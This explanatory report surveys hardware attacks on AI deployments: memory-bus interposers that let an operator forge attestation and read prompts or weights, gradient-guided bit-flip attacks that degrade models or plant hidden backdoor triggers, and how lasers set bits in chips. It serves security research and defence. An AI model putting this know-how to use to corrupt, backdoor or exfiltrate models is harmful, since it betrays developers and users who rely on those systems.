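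Intel once sold processors that worked like the last column. The version of SGX (Intel's older trusted execution environment) for personal computers changed the encryption with every write. *TEE Anchor* reports that Intel has discontinued it, partly because of its performance. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that the server version dropped this protection to encrypt up to 1 TB of memory, compared with 512 MB in the earlier version.

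### Three interposer attacks from 2025

Three research teams, with some members in common, attacked this encryption in 2025. Each used an interposer, a small board placed between a memory module and its socket.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is a passive attack. According to Intel, the researchers recorded ciphertext from SGX memory and built a dictionary like the one above for data with few possible values. An attacker can use this method to obtain attestation keys, which a processor uses to sign statements about its hardware and the software it is running.

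Battering RAM is an active attack. Researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer that changes addresses on the bus so that two different addresses lead to the same place in memory. The processor guards only one of them, and the attacker can use the other. In the toy example, the attacker could save the code 9F while it is at address A, wait until the program has stored a 7 there, and put 9F back. The processor would then read 5, and AES-XTS would not reveal that the data is out of date. Intel says that the researchers gained arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX. According to KU Leuven, the attack also works on AMD servers.

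Some of the same researchers had already created such duplicate addresses in *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025), which needed only one-time access to a memory module. The manufacturers responded by adding a start-up check for duplicates. An interposer can pass this check by changing the addresses only after start-up.

WireTap and Battering RAM targeted DDR4, the previous generation of server memory. The WireTap team extended its passive method to DDR5 with TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues say no one had tapped DDR5 in this way before. They tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists the fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6.

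| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Type | Passive | Active | Passive |
| Processors | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Third-generation Intel Xeon, AMD servers | Intel Xeon (fourth and fifth generation, Xeon 6), AMD Zen 5 |
| Protection broken | SGX | SGX, AMD's SEV | SGX, Intel's newer TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP |
| What the attacker gets | A dictionary for SGX memory, which can expose attestation keys | Read and write access to SGX memory, which can expose attestation keys | Intel's key for certifying attestations; signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD |

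### How TEE.fail recovers a key

A 16-byte block has too many possible values for a dictionary to cover them all. Chuang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a moment when the program handles only a few values, which depend on a secret.

Intel's attestation keys use the ECDSA signature scheme. For each signature, the program picks a new secret number *k* and multiplies a known point on a curve by it. To save time, it first fills a table with small multiples of the point, then goes through *k* a few bits at a time and picks the matching table entry. If it handles four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries. The attacker records the ciphertext of each entry while the program fills the table, and later recognizes which entry the program picks. Each match reveals four bits, so 64 matches reveal a 256-bit *k*.

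The value of *k* for a single signature is enough to calculate the permanent key *d*. The two published halves of a signature, *r* and *s*, satisfy

*s* = (*z* + *r*·*d*)/*k*, and therefore *d* = (*s*·*k* − *z*)/*r*,

where *z* comes from the signed message and all the arithmetic is modulo a public number. Chuang and colleagues report that they extracted Intel's key from one signing operation. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's own checks rated it as trusted.

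On AMD's processors, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a protected virtual machine. The library's code is "constant-time", written so that its running time doesn't depend on the secret. AMD had also added a feature that hides the ciphertext from other software on the machine. Neither measure protects against someone who reads the ciphertext directly from the bus. Unmitigated Risk, a security website, lists TEE.fail as extracting attestation keys from both Intel and AMD, but Chuang and colleagues claim this only for Intel.

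Intel requires at least eight memory modules for these protections, which gives 16 channels, and the interposer could observe only one of them. Much of the data would also normally stay in the processor's cache. Work with emulated probes had not shown how an attacker would deal with these problems on real hardware. Chuang and colleagues solved them by taking control of the operating system, which let them place the data they wanted on the tapped channel, force it out of the cache and run the protected program in small steps.

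Assuming control of the operating system is fair, because a trusted execution environment is supposed to withstand a hostile one. But this assumption restricts the attack to people who control both the hardware and the system software, such as the machine's operator. A visitor who gets a few minutes beside the server would also need to take over the operating system.

Attackers can also steal such keys without a probe. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract the secret seed behind the attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

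### What TEE.fail means for AI

Before sending confidential prompts or weights to a rented machine, a customer can request attestation from its processor and its GPU. The customer is meant to send the data only if both signed statements pass verification.

With the extracted Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false statements about the processor. For the GPU, they took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. They tested this on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications under TDX, using a notebook-hosting tool and a language model front end. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without protection from a trusted execution environment.

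A dishonest operator could use this to read the prompts and answers of customers who believe that the hardware protects them. If a developer sent a model's weights to the machine because the attestation looked valid, the operator could copy those too. But the operator has to carry out the attack before the customer sends the data. Chuang and colleagues didn't read weights from GPU memory, and they don't report extracting a key from an NVIDIA chip, so the operator couldn't use this attack to copy a model that already runs on a properly protected GPU.

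Other accounts are less precise. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, a blog post by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, quotes a news report that TEE.fail defeats the newest protections from "all three chipmakers", and *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* also lists NVIDIA's among those defeated. For NVIDIA, this is true in that customers could no longer rely on the attestation, but the attack didn't break the GPU's own encryption or its control over who can read its memory.

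It's less clear whether a tap on encrypted main memory could recover weights directly. A 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights, which can take 2¹²⁸ combinations, so an attacker who can't guess the weights in advance has no practical way to build a dictionary for them. The attacker might be able to recover them indirectly, from intermediate results with fewer possible values. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by analysing ciphertext, which suggests that deterministic encryption can expose more than keys.

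### Memory inside the GPU package

The techniques described so far are hard to apply to a data-centre GPU, which holds the weights in HBM. A server's memory module plugs into a standard socket, so an attacker can remove the module and insert an interposer between it and the socket. HBM has no socket because the manufacturer seals it into the GPU's package.

Each HBM stack on an H100 also has 1,024 data wires, compared with 64 on an ordinary memory module, not counting those for error correction. Even if an attacker opened the package without destroying the GPU, they would have to make contact with very fine wiring while the memory kept working at full speed.

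In their slides on BadRAM, an attack on memory modules, De Meulemeester and colleagues name strong cryptography and highly integrated memory as the two principled countermeasures, but they add that integrated memory is inflexible and limited in size.

*CloakLM* is more pessimistic, arguing that an attacker with physical access could recover plaintext weights from HBM by probing the hardware, even in confidential mode. This assumes both that the weights are unencrypted in HBM and that an attacker can probe it, and the evidence for these two claims is not equally good.

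The claim that HBM holds plaintext is well supported for the Hopper generation but disputed for Blackwell. The evidence that someone could read it with a probe is much weaker. *CloakLM* cites Hermes as its example of a physical attack, but Hermes recorded PCIe traffic. It also cites TunnelS, which copied the contents of HBM through modified driver software, without a probe. WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all tapped main memory rather than HBM.

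None of these experiments shows that anyone has tapped HBM while it was running, so the danger is still inferred from how the memory works. The inference is reasonable, since anyone who can make contact with a wire can read plaintext on it. But making contact is the difficult part, and a developer worried about weights in HBM has more reason to fear drivers and other software that can already read the memory.

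### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD say their products were never meant to stop interposer attacks, and neither disputes that the attacks work. In its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel refers to a paper it published in 2021 that described the limits of AES-XTS against physical attackers. It doesn't plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, though it says an integrity mode on some newer processors can provide additional protection against duplicate addresses. Intel took the same position after TEE.fail. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise calls physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP and says it plans no mitigations.

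The Battering RAM team confirmed to SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates can't fix the weakness. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says it can't change the encryption engine in existing processors with an update.

The researchers answer that many customers use the technology for exactly the purpose that the manufacturers exclude. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks where anyone can add a machine, wherever it is, as long as it passes attestation. Each machine's operator is a stranger with unlimited physical access to it. These networks use the hardware so that they don't have to trust the operator, but the manufacturers depend on the operator to keep attackers away from it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, goes further and writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

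Schneier's claim is too strong if it refers to the manufacturers' technical documents, because Intel had stated the limits four years earlier. It is fairer as a description of how people understand the product. KU Leuven describes confidential computing as a way to shield data "even from the cloud provider itself", and a cloud provider has access to its own servers. The university also says an attacker could reach the motherboard through maintenance staff or government surveillance.

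How much this matters to an AI developer depends on who runs the machine. A large cloud company has guards, records of who enters the building and a reputation to lose, so a developer who rents GPUs there may rely on it for physical security. An unknown operator offers none of these assurances. Attestation was supposed to make up for that, but the developer can't tell from a valid signature where the machine is or whether someone has fitted an interposer.

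## Which flipped bits change a model's answer: calculation and simulation

The attacks described so far copy a model or the data it handles. An attacker who wants the model to give wrong answers has to change something, and the stored weights are an obvious target. Most researchers who study such changes flip bits in a software copy of the model, not in hardware.

### What one bit is worth

Many deployed models store each weight as an 8-bit integer, and multiply all the integers in a layer by one shared scale to get the real weights. This is called quantization. The integers are in a format called two's complement, where the top bit counts negatively:

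value = −128·*b*₇ + 64·*b*₆ + 32·*b*₅ + 16·*b*₄ + 8·*b*₃ + 4·*b*₂ + 2·*b*₁ + *b*₀

As an 8-bit integer, 3 is 00000011. Flipping the lowest bit gives 2, and flipping the second-highest gives 67. Flipping the top bit subtracts 128, so 3 becomes −125. With a scale of 0.01, the weight goes from 0.03 to −1.25. No flip can take the stored integer outside the range from −128 to 127.

Floating-point numbers have no such tight limit. A 32-bit number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and for ordinary values

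value = ±2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + fraction),

where *E* is the number formed by the exponent bits. For 0.5, the fraction is zero and *E* is 126, or 01111110 in binary.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7×10³⁸ |

In the last row, *E* becomes 254 and the value becomes 2¹²⁷. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, also has eight exponent bits, so the jump is the same. The older FP16 format has only five exponent bits. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) calculate in *SBFA* that the same flip in FP16 turns 0.5 into 32,768.

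Floating-point models are therefore easy to break. In a simulation in *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight made ResNet-18, a standard image network, useless. Such crude damage is also easy to notice, because huge values can overflow into infinity or "not a number", and the program may stop with an error. *BitHydra* (2025) reports that just a few arbitrary bit flips often had this result in language models, and that models that kept running often produced garbled symbols.

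### From one bit to a wrong label

Suppose the last layer of an 8-bit image classifier receives two activations, 2 and 5, and chooses between "cat" and "dog". For each class, it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. We can leave out the shared scale because it doesn't affect which score is higher.

| | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 and 10 | 3×2 + 10×5 = 56 |
| Dog | 10 and 4 | 10×2 + 4×5 = 40 |
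| Cat, after the top bit of the 3 flips | −125 and 10 | −125×2 + 10×5 = −200 |

The flip changes the model's answer from "cat" to "dog". None of the other seven bits in that weight would have changed the answer. Flipping either of the two lowest bits lowers the "cat" score by at most 4 points, and flipping any of the remaining five raises it.

The four weights contain 32 bits, and ten of them would change the label if flipped alone. Some of the ten are well below the most significant bit. For example, flipping the bit worth 8 in the dog's second weight turns 4 into 12 and raises the dog's score to 80. A flip changes the weight by an amount that depends on the bit's position, and the score changes by that amount times the activation. If an image's first activation were 0, turning the 3 into −125 would not change its scores.

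A flip in an earlier layer is harder to follow by hand, because its effect passes through every later layer. With millions of bits to choose from, an attacker needs a quick way to estimate which flips matter.

### The bit-flip attack

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's outputs are, and the gradient shows how fast the loss rises or falls as a weight changes. Developers calculate the gradient during training to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. Rakin and colleagues use it to choose bit flips that raise the loss instead.

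The two's complement formula turns the gradient of a weight *w* into a gradient for each of its bits. For the lower seven bits,

∂*L*/∂*b*ᵢ = 2ⁱ × scale × ∂*L*/∂*w*,

and for the top bit the factor 2ⁱ becomes −128. Within one weight, the top bit's gradient is thus 128 times as large as the lowest bit's, so the ranking favors high bits automatically. The sign indicates the direction. A positive gradient means that turning a 0 into a 1 should raise the loss, and a negative one means that turning a 1 into a 0 should.

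The search then works as follows:

1. Run a small batch of inputs through the model and calculate the gradient of the loss for every weight bit.
2. In each layer, pick the bit with the largest gradient, ignoring its sign.
3. Flip that bit if the flip should raise the loss, measure the actual loss, and restore the bit.
4. Compare the layers and keep the flip that did the most damage.
5. Start again with the changed model, until its accuracy is low enough.

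The attacker needs the third step because a gradient is only reliable for small changes, and flipping the top bit is a large change. Testing one candidate per layer takes far less computation than testing every bit. The attacker doesn't need the training data or correct labels. Rakin and colleagues used 128 or 256 images and measured the loss against the undamaged model's outputs.

Their best-known result is for an 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories. Thirteen flips among 93 million bits reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than random guessing. Flipping 100 random bits instead lowered it by only 0.6%, so the network tolerates most flips but depends heavily on a few bits. Liu and colleagues' 2017 method also used gradients, but according to Dumont and colleagues, it needed hundreds of faults on a typical ResNet, even though it attacked floating-point models,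 which are more fragile.

People often cite 13 flips to show how fragile networks are, but the number varies a lot between runs. Rakin and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with different sample images. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image test, the attack needed 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31 flips for an 8-bit ResNet-32, and between 14 and 50 for a 4-bit ResNet-44. *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) criticizes this variability and the lack of a budget for the attacker. The budget matters on real hardware because every extra flip requires another fault in the right place.

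### Degraded accuracy, chosen labels and hidden triggers

Making a model fail on every input is the simplest aim, and probably the easiest to detect. An attacker may instead want one particular wrong answer. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents two attacks of this kind. One makes the model give a chosen wrong label to a chosen input. The other plants a hidden trigger, so that the model works normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker designed, and then gives the attacker's label. All the figures below are for an 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

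| Aim | Method | Bit flips | Success | Effect on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded accuracy | Bit-flip attack | 13 | Accuracy falls to 0.1% | None spared |
| A chosen wrong label for one chosen input | Single sample attack | 7.37 on average | 100% | 0.09% lower accuracy |
| A hidden trigger | Triggered samples attack | 3.4 on average | 95.63% | 0.05% lower accuracy |

Bai and colleagues treat both of their attacks as one optimization problem. They look for a set of at most *k* flips that minimizes

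λ₁ × (failure to produce the attacker's label) + λ₂ × (errors on ordinary inputs).

The factors λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. The single sample attack only changes weights in the last layer that lead to the correct class or the attacker's class. In the cat-and-dog example, the flips would lower the cat's score and raise the dog's for one photograph, while keeping the two scores in the same order for most other photographs. A bit can only be 0 or 1, so the attacker can't approach a solution in small steps. Bai and colleagues therefore rewrite the problem with continuous values.

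The triggered attack needs fewer flips, probably because it optimizes a trigger pattern in the input together with the bits. But the attacker has to include that pattern in the input each time they want to change the model's answer.

Other variants have different goals. Bai and colleagues describe T-BFA as an attack that makes a model assign every image, or every image of one class, to a class the attacker picks. *BitHydra* tries to increase the cost of running a language model, so the flips must leave its text readable. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025) plants a hidden trigger with a single flip, on the grounds that flipping several bits at once is very difficult in practice.

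### Single flips in language models

Larger language models have thousands of times as many weights as ResNet-18, which has about 12 million, so one might expect a single flipped bit not to matter. Some early results supported this. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights still classified film reviews with 94% accuracy after 500 sign bits were flipped.

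Guo and colleagues then showed that one well-chosen flip can be enough. They only consider flips that keep the weight between the smallest and largest values already in its layer, which avoids numerical errors and defeats a simple check for extreme weights. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, turning 0.5 into 32,768 is excluded, but turning it into −0.5 is allowed. They score each weight by

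|gradient| × largest change that one allowed flip can make,

and test the 100 highest-scoring candidates. The search skips the rest of a layer as soon as no remaining weight could make the list. For a model with 14 billion weights, this left 15,569 scores to calculate, and the whole attack took about 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

They tested seven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on two tasks: the film reviews and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. In BF16, one flip pushed every model below chance on both tasks. When they attacked only 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of the 14 cases. But a model described as "8-bit" often keeps some small groups of weights in floating point, and when the attack could also target those, it succeeded in all 14 cases.

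The 8-bit format seems to leave fewer fatal bits. On MMLU, between 8 and 53 of the 100 candidate bits were fatal on their own in BF16. With only 8-bit weights available, six models had two such bits each and Gemma had none.

These results are close to a best case for the attacker. Guo and colleagues report the best of three runs, measured on 100 questions. In most cases, accuracy fell to zero. Random guessing on MMLU would score 25%, so the models had probably stopped giving valid answers. The changed weight may look normal, but anyone reading the output would see that something was wrong.

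Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, tested how many candidate bits are harmful. They flipped the top 64 candidates from each of five search methods on three models, one at a time, with the affected weights in 8-bit form. The table counts the flips that removed at least a tenth of a model's MMLU accuracy.

| Search method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
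|---|---|---|---|
| DNL (no real data) | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 1 of 64 |
| 1-DNL (no real data) | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| GDF (uses unusually large activations) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| AttentionBreaker (evolutionary search) | 64 | 0 | 63 |
| The search of Rakin and colleagues | 4 | 5 | 45 |

Altogether, 747 of the 960 flips reduced accuracy by less than a tenth. Most of these methods look for bits to flip together, so a bit they select may do little harm alone. The choice of method matters a lot, though. Almost all the bits AttentionBreaker found in two models were harmful, but it found no harmful bits in the third.

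The accuracy figures understate the damage to Llama-2. The undamaged model scored only 47.1%, so it would lose less than half its accuracy even if it fell to random guessing. Wang and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. It rose from 8.43 to over 1,000 for 61 of the 64 AttentionBreaker flips, which is a complete breakdown. For at least 14 flips found with the search of Rakin and colleagues, Llama-2 lost less than a tenth of its accuracy but gave the same answer to more than half of the questions, most often "A".

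Random flips are a poor attack on language models too, though they can do damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped a random 0.03% of the weight bits in OPT-125M, a small language model, in each of 500 trials. Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 trials, and the worst reached 6,442. A single flip could reproduce some of these failures. But given the model's size, each trial involved roughly 200,000 flips, so an attacker with no way to search for the right bits would need about that many for a one-in-twenty chance of raising perplexity above 100.

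### What the simulated attacker can do

Bai and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and where they are in memory, and can flip any bit precisely. Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) make similar assumptions in *DeepNcode* and call this the worst case for the defender. These assumptions suit the paper's purpose, which is to test a way of encoding weights so that an attacker needs more flips, but they are much less suitable for estimating how likely an attack is.

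The assumption that the attacker knows the weights is the easiest to accept, because anyone can download an open model and run the search on it. The victim's model needn't be identical to the one searched. Developers often build models that accept images on top of a public language model. Wang and colleagues took the bits they had found in Llama-2 and flipped the same positions in three such models without searching again. Flipping all 64 AttentionBreaker bits reduced each model's accuracy by at least half. For a private model, however, the attacker would first have to extract the weights, or a copy close enough for the search to work.

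That an attacker can reach any bit is a stronger assumption. The searches give a position within the model, such as bit 7 of a certain weight in layer 12, and Wang and colleagues note that this isn't a physical memory address. Bai and colleagues write that Rowhammer and lasers can "precisely flip any bit", which is too optimistic. The attack in *DeepHammer* (2020), which used Rowhammer, first requires a profile of which memory cells can flip and in which direction. Its search then goes down the ranking of harmful bits and keeps a bit only if an available page of memory has a cell at the same position that can flip in the right direction.

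An attack that misses the best bit can still succeed, since other bits may also work. In one Llama model, Guo and colleagues excluded the component that contained most of the critical bits and still found 18 fatal flips elsewhere. An attacker has far fewer alternatives in a model with only two fatal bits among billions.

Simulations also usually leave a flipped bit in place for the whole test. This is a fair model of an uncorrected flip in DRAM, but not of a transient laser fault, which the attacker has to repeat for every input.

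### When a fault can only turn a 0 into a 1

The laser experiments by Dumont and colleagues produced only bit-sets (changes from 0 to 1). The search by Rakin and colleagues assumes that bits can flip either way and uses both directions, so an attacker limited to bit-sets cannot make the flips it calls for from 1 to 0.

This hardly helps the defender in the cat-and-dog example. Nine of the ten flips that change the label turn a 0 into a 1, including the one that turns 3 into −125. The tenth would have to turn the bit worth 8 in the cat's second weight from 1 to 0.

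But all four weights in that example are positive. In two's complement, small positive numbers begin with a row of 0s and small negative numbers with a row of 1s. The number −3 is 11111101, so setting its only 0 turns it into −1. No bit-set can make a negative weight positive or push it further below zero, though one can make a positive weight strongly negative or much larger. Trained networks usually have many weights on both sides of zero, so a large share of their weights are much less useful to the attacker.

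The restriction to bit-sets removes even less of the danger in floating point. Most weights in a trained network are between −2 and 2, and every weight in this range has a 0 as its top exponent bit. The most destructive flip is of that bit, so it is nearly always a bit-set. An attacker can also make the subtler change from 0.5 to −0.5, but not the reverse.

In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) adapted the bit-flip attack to this restriction, so that the simulation selects only bits the laser can change. The French research organization CEA reports in *Laying the groundwork for robust AI certifications* that a similar attack with bit-sets can also extract information from a protected model, including the values of weights, which most simulated attacks assume are already known.

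## How a laser changes a bit in a chip

The circuit under the laser beam determines which bits an attacker can change, in which direction and for how long, so the attacker can't choose bits as freely as in a simulation.

Engineers first aimed lasers at chips to imitate the effects of radiation, because a laser was cheaper and more practical than a particle accelerator (Selmke, Pollanka and colleagues, *On the application of Two-Photon Absorption for Laser Fault Injection attacks*, 2022). In 2002, Skorobogatov and Anderson showed that an attacker could use the same effect.

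### From light to current

Silicon absorbs a single photon only if the photon has enough energy to free an electron, which takes about 1.12 electronvolts at room temperature. A photon's energy in electronvolts is roughly 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, so the wavelength must be below about 1,110 nm. The main studies use near-infrared light at 1,064 nm, whose photons have about 1.17 electronvolts, just above the minimum.

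Each freed electron leaves behind a positively charged gap, called a hole. In most of the silicon, electrons and holes soon recombine with no effect. But a transistor contains junctions, where two differently treated regions of silicon meet, and some of these have a strong electric field. The field pulls electrons and holes apart, which creates a current. *Fault Model Analysis of Laser-Induced Faults in SRAM Memory Cells* (Roscian, Sarafianos and colleagues, 2013) describes a sharp peak in this current within picoseconds, followed by a slower tail as the junction collects the remaining charges.

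An inverter is a simple circuit that outputs the opposite of its input. One of its two transistors is on and holds the output at the correct level, while the other is off. If laser light hits a sensitive junction of the transistor that is off, it creates a current that pulls the output towards the wrong level, while the transistor that is on pulls it back. If the laser's current is large enough, the output is briefly wrong, then recovers when the light stops. The error has a lasting effect only if another part of the chip stores or uses the wrong value before the output recovers.

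### Through the back of the chip

Layers of metal cover the transistors on the front of a chip. Petryk, Kabin and colleagues (2026), who aimed a laser at the front of an encryption chip in *Case Study*, note that this metal can reflect, scatter or absorb the beam. An attacker can avoid the metal by aiming at the back of the chip, but the light then has to pass through the silicon base to reach the transistors.

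The wavelength is therefore a compromise. In silicon, the intensity of the light falls with depth *z* as

*I*(*z*) = *I*₀ × e^(−α*z*),

where *I*₀ is the intensity at the surface and α measures how strongly silicon absorbs that wavelength. If α is large, the light disappears before it gets to the transistors. If α is almost zero, the light gets there but frees hardly any electrons. Selmke and colleagues simulated beams focused 70 µm below the surface. At 800 nm, the silicon absorbed nearly all the light before that depth, whereas at 1,064 nm enough got through.

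The attacker usually has to open the package first, because its plastic blocks the beam. Dumont and colleagues opened their microcontroller from the back, and a few points in their scan are missing because some plastic still covered the flash memory. Attackers often thin the silicon too, so that it absorbs less light. Selmke and colleagues warn that thinning can be expensive and damage the chip, but using a stronger beam instead can destroy it.

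Researchers have tested a way to avoid thinning the chip, using light of around 2,000 nm. A single photon at this wavelength has too little energy to free an electron, so the silicon is almost transparent. But where the beam is very intense, an electron can absorb two photons at once, which together have enough energy to free it. This happens only near the focus, so the light frees few electrons elsewhere.

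### Static memory keeps the wrong value

A cell of static memory, or SRAM, consists mainly of two inverters in a loop, each keeping the other in its current state. If light holds one inverter's output at the wrong level for long enough, the other inverter switches too. The loop then keeps the wrong value after the light is gone, until the program overwrites it or the power goes off. On a microcontroller, this could corrupt a stored activation.

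The stored bit determines which transistors are off and where light can change the bit. A beam on one part of the cell can turn a 0 into a 1, and a beam on another part can cause a bit-reset, which turns a 1 into a 0. To invert the bit regardless of its value, the beam would have to hit a place that is sensitive in both states.

Roscian and colleagues looked for a place in a 9 by 4 µm cell where the laser could flip both a 0 and a 1. At each point, they wrote a 0 or a 1, fired the laser and read the cell again. The areas where the laser changed a 0 to a 1 almost touched those where it changed a 1 to a 0, but they never overlapped, even with wider beams. In a circuit simulation of a point near the border, the circuit lost 3.15 picocoulombs of charge when the cell held a 1, and the bit changed to 0. When the cell held a 0, the same shot removed only about 0.03 picocoulombs and the bit stayed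 the same.

Roscian and colleagues also scanned the working memory of a microcontroller. They again found no true flips, and almost every fault affected only one bit. Theory predicts four sensitive areas per cell, but two of them never produced a fault, and the researchers do not explain why.

### Flash gives a wrong reading

Flash memory stores a bit as electric charge in an insulated part of a transistor. To read the bit, the chip applies a fixed voltage, and a circuit called a sense amplifier compares the current through the cell with a reference. *Switching Off your Device Does Not Protect Against Fault Attacks* (Grandamme, Tissot and colleagues, 2024) describes a convention in which a charged cell lets through less current than the reference and counts as 0, while an empty cell lets through more and counts as 1.

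Suppose the reference is 10 units, and the currents are 4 units for a charged cell and 16 for an empty one. If the laser adds 8 units during a read, the totals are 12 and 24. Both are above 10, so the chip reads a 1 either way. The charge in the cell doesn't change, so the next read without the laser is correct.

This fits the results of Dumont and colleagues, who produced only bit-sets in the flash of their 90 nm microcontroller. They loaded a word of 32 zeros and fired the laser as the chip read it. As they moved the beam across the memory, it turned each bit into a 1 in turn, from the first to the last. Moving the beam at right angles to this path made no difference. With two beams, they could set two chosen bits in the same read.

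The laser's position selects the bit because each bit line runs through the whole array and serves every word, so moving along a line always affects the same bit (Dumont, 2022). The chip studied by Grandamme and colleagues has the same type of processor core and the same amount of flash, with 2,048 columns of cells across about 1,400 µm, or 64 columns for each of the 32 bits. If the columns for one bit are next to each other, they form a strip about 44 µm wide. The 15 µm beam used by Dumont and colleagues would cover about 22 columns and fit inside one strip.

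This would also explain a result in *Single-bit Laser Fault Model in NOR Flash Memories*, which tested flash from two manufacturers. A beam more than 20 µm wide, far larger than the transistors, could set a single bit.

### When the faulty bit belongs to an instruction

*Laser-induced Single-bit Faults in Flash Memory* (Colombier, Menu and colleagues, 2018) shows that a laser can corrupt single bits of instructions as they travel from flash to the processor, without altering the stored program.

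Part of an instruction specifies the operation, and the rest specifies which registers (small storage locations in the processor) or numbers to use. The examples below use ARM's compact 16-bit instruction format, and each involves setting a single bit to 1.

| Original instruction | Bits before | Bits after | Instruction the processor carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put 5 in a register | Operation 00100 | 00101 | Compare the register with 5 |
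| Add 5 to a register | Operation 00110 | 00111 | Subtract 5 from the register |
| Put 5 in a register | Number 00000101 | 00000111 | Put 7 in the register |

In the first row, the register keeps its old value because a comparison doesn't write to it. Researchers would call this an instruction skip because the rest of the program continues almost as if the processor had left out the instruction, although it actually carried out a different one. In the second row, the calculation goes wrong in a way that doesn't resemble a skip.

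### Why "bit flip" can mislead

Papers on faults often use "bit flip" for any change to a bit. Dumont and colleagues, for example, write that lasers can cause "single bit-flips" in static memory, then in the next sentence describe the same faults as bit-sets and bit-resets. In a strict fault model, a bit flip is a fault that inverts the bit whatever its value. Roscian and colleagues never observed a fault of this kind.

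The term "bit flip" can suggest that the change lasts. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a study of memory-protection hardware, defines bit flips as persistent faults that remain until something overwrites them, and lists lasers as a practical way to cause them. That definition fits an SRAM cell, but not a bit that was wrong only during one read from flash.

| Target | What changes | Possible change | How long it lasts |
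|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM cell | The stored bit | 0 to 1 or 1 to 0, depending on where the beam hits | Until the next write or loss of power |
| Weight read from flash | The copy sent to the processor | 0 to 1 | That read |
| Instruction read from flash | The instruction sent to the processor | 0 to 1 | That fetch |
| Flash heated while the chip is off | The stored bit | 0 to 1 | Until someone reprograms the memory |

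The last row is an exception to the rule that flash keeps its contents. Grandamme and colleagues repeatedly fired a laser at the flash of an unpowered microcontroller. Without power, the junctions don't produce the usual current, but the beam heats the cells and lets charge escape. The bits were still wrong when they switched the chip back on. The attacker doesn't have to time the shot, and sensors that need power can't detect the attack.

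Lasers can also cause lasting damage in other ways. Dutertre, Pommies and Bertrand, in *Tampering with the flash memory of microcontrollers*, report permanent faults from laser light during reads. Grandamme and colleagues also mention an experiment in which a laser hit the flash during a write and turned 1s into 0s. A defender therefore can't assume that a laser attack on flash leaves the stored model intact.

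### Spot size and smaller transistors

Diffraction limits how tightly a lens can focus light, and the smallest practical spot in these experiments is about 1 µm wide. In 2002, that was narrow enough to hit a single transistor on a chip made with 1.2 µm technology. On newer chips, the same spot covers several transistors, so a laser might no longer be able to change just one bit.

Experiments on static memory in two programmable chips, one 90 nm and one 45 nm, showed that a laser could change bits in both, though with limitations on the 45 nm chip. *Laser Fault Injection at the CMOS 28 nm Technology Node* (Dutertre, Beroulle and colleagues, 2018) also describes a test on a 40 nm flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. The areas where the laser set the bit to 1 were still clearly separate from those where it reset the bit to 0.

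They then tested 28 nm circuits. On a block of 64 flip-flops, a 1 µm laser spot caused 136 faults in one scan, of which 96 changed one bit and 40 changed two. Each flip-flop measured about 1.2 by 4.5 µm, so a 5 µm spot covers an area equal to three or four of them. Even so, at about twelve times the minimum energy needed for a fault, 9 of the 31 faults from the larger spot affected only one bit. True flips occurred only at a few points where sensitive areas overlapped.

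Those circuits were holding their data constant. Dutertre and colleagues aimed the 5 µm spot at a running encryption circuit and recorded 26,380 faults, of which 19,413 (73.6%) changed a single bit. Because that percentage leaves out shots that caused no fault, it isn't the chance that an attacker's next shot will work.

A laser spot wider than a cell can still change only one bit, because the beam is strongest in the middle and only certain junctions are sensitive. Some cells inside the spot don't receive enough light at a sensitive junction to change.

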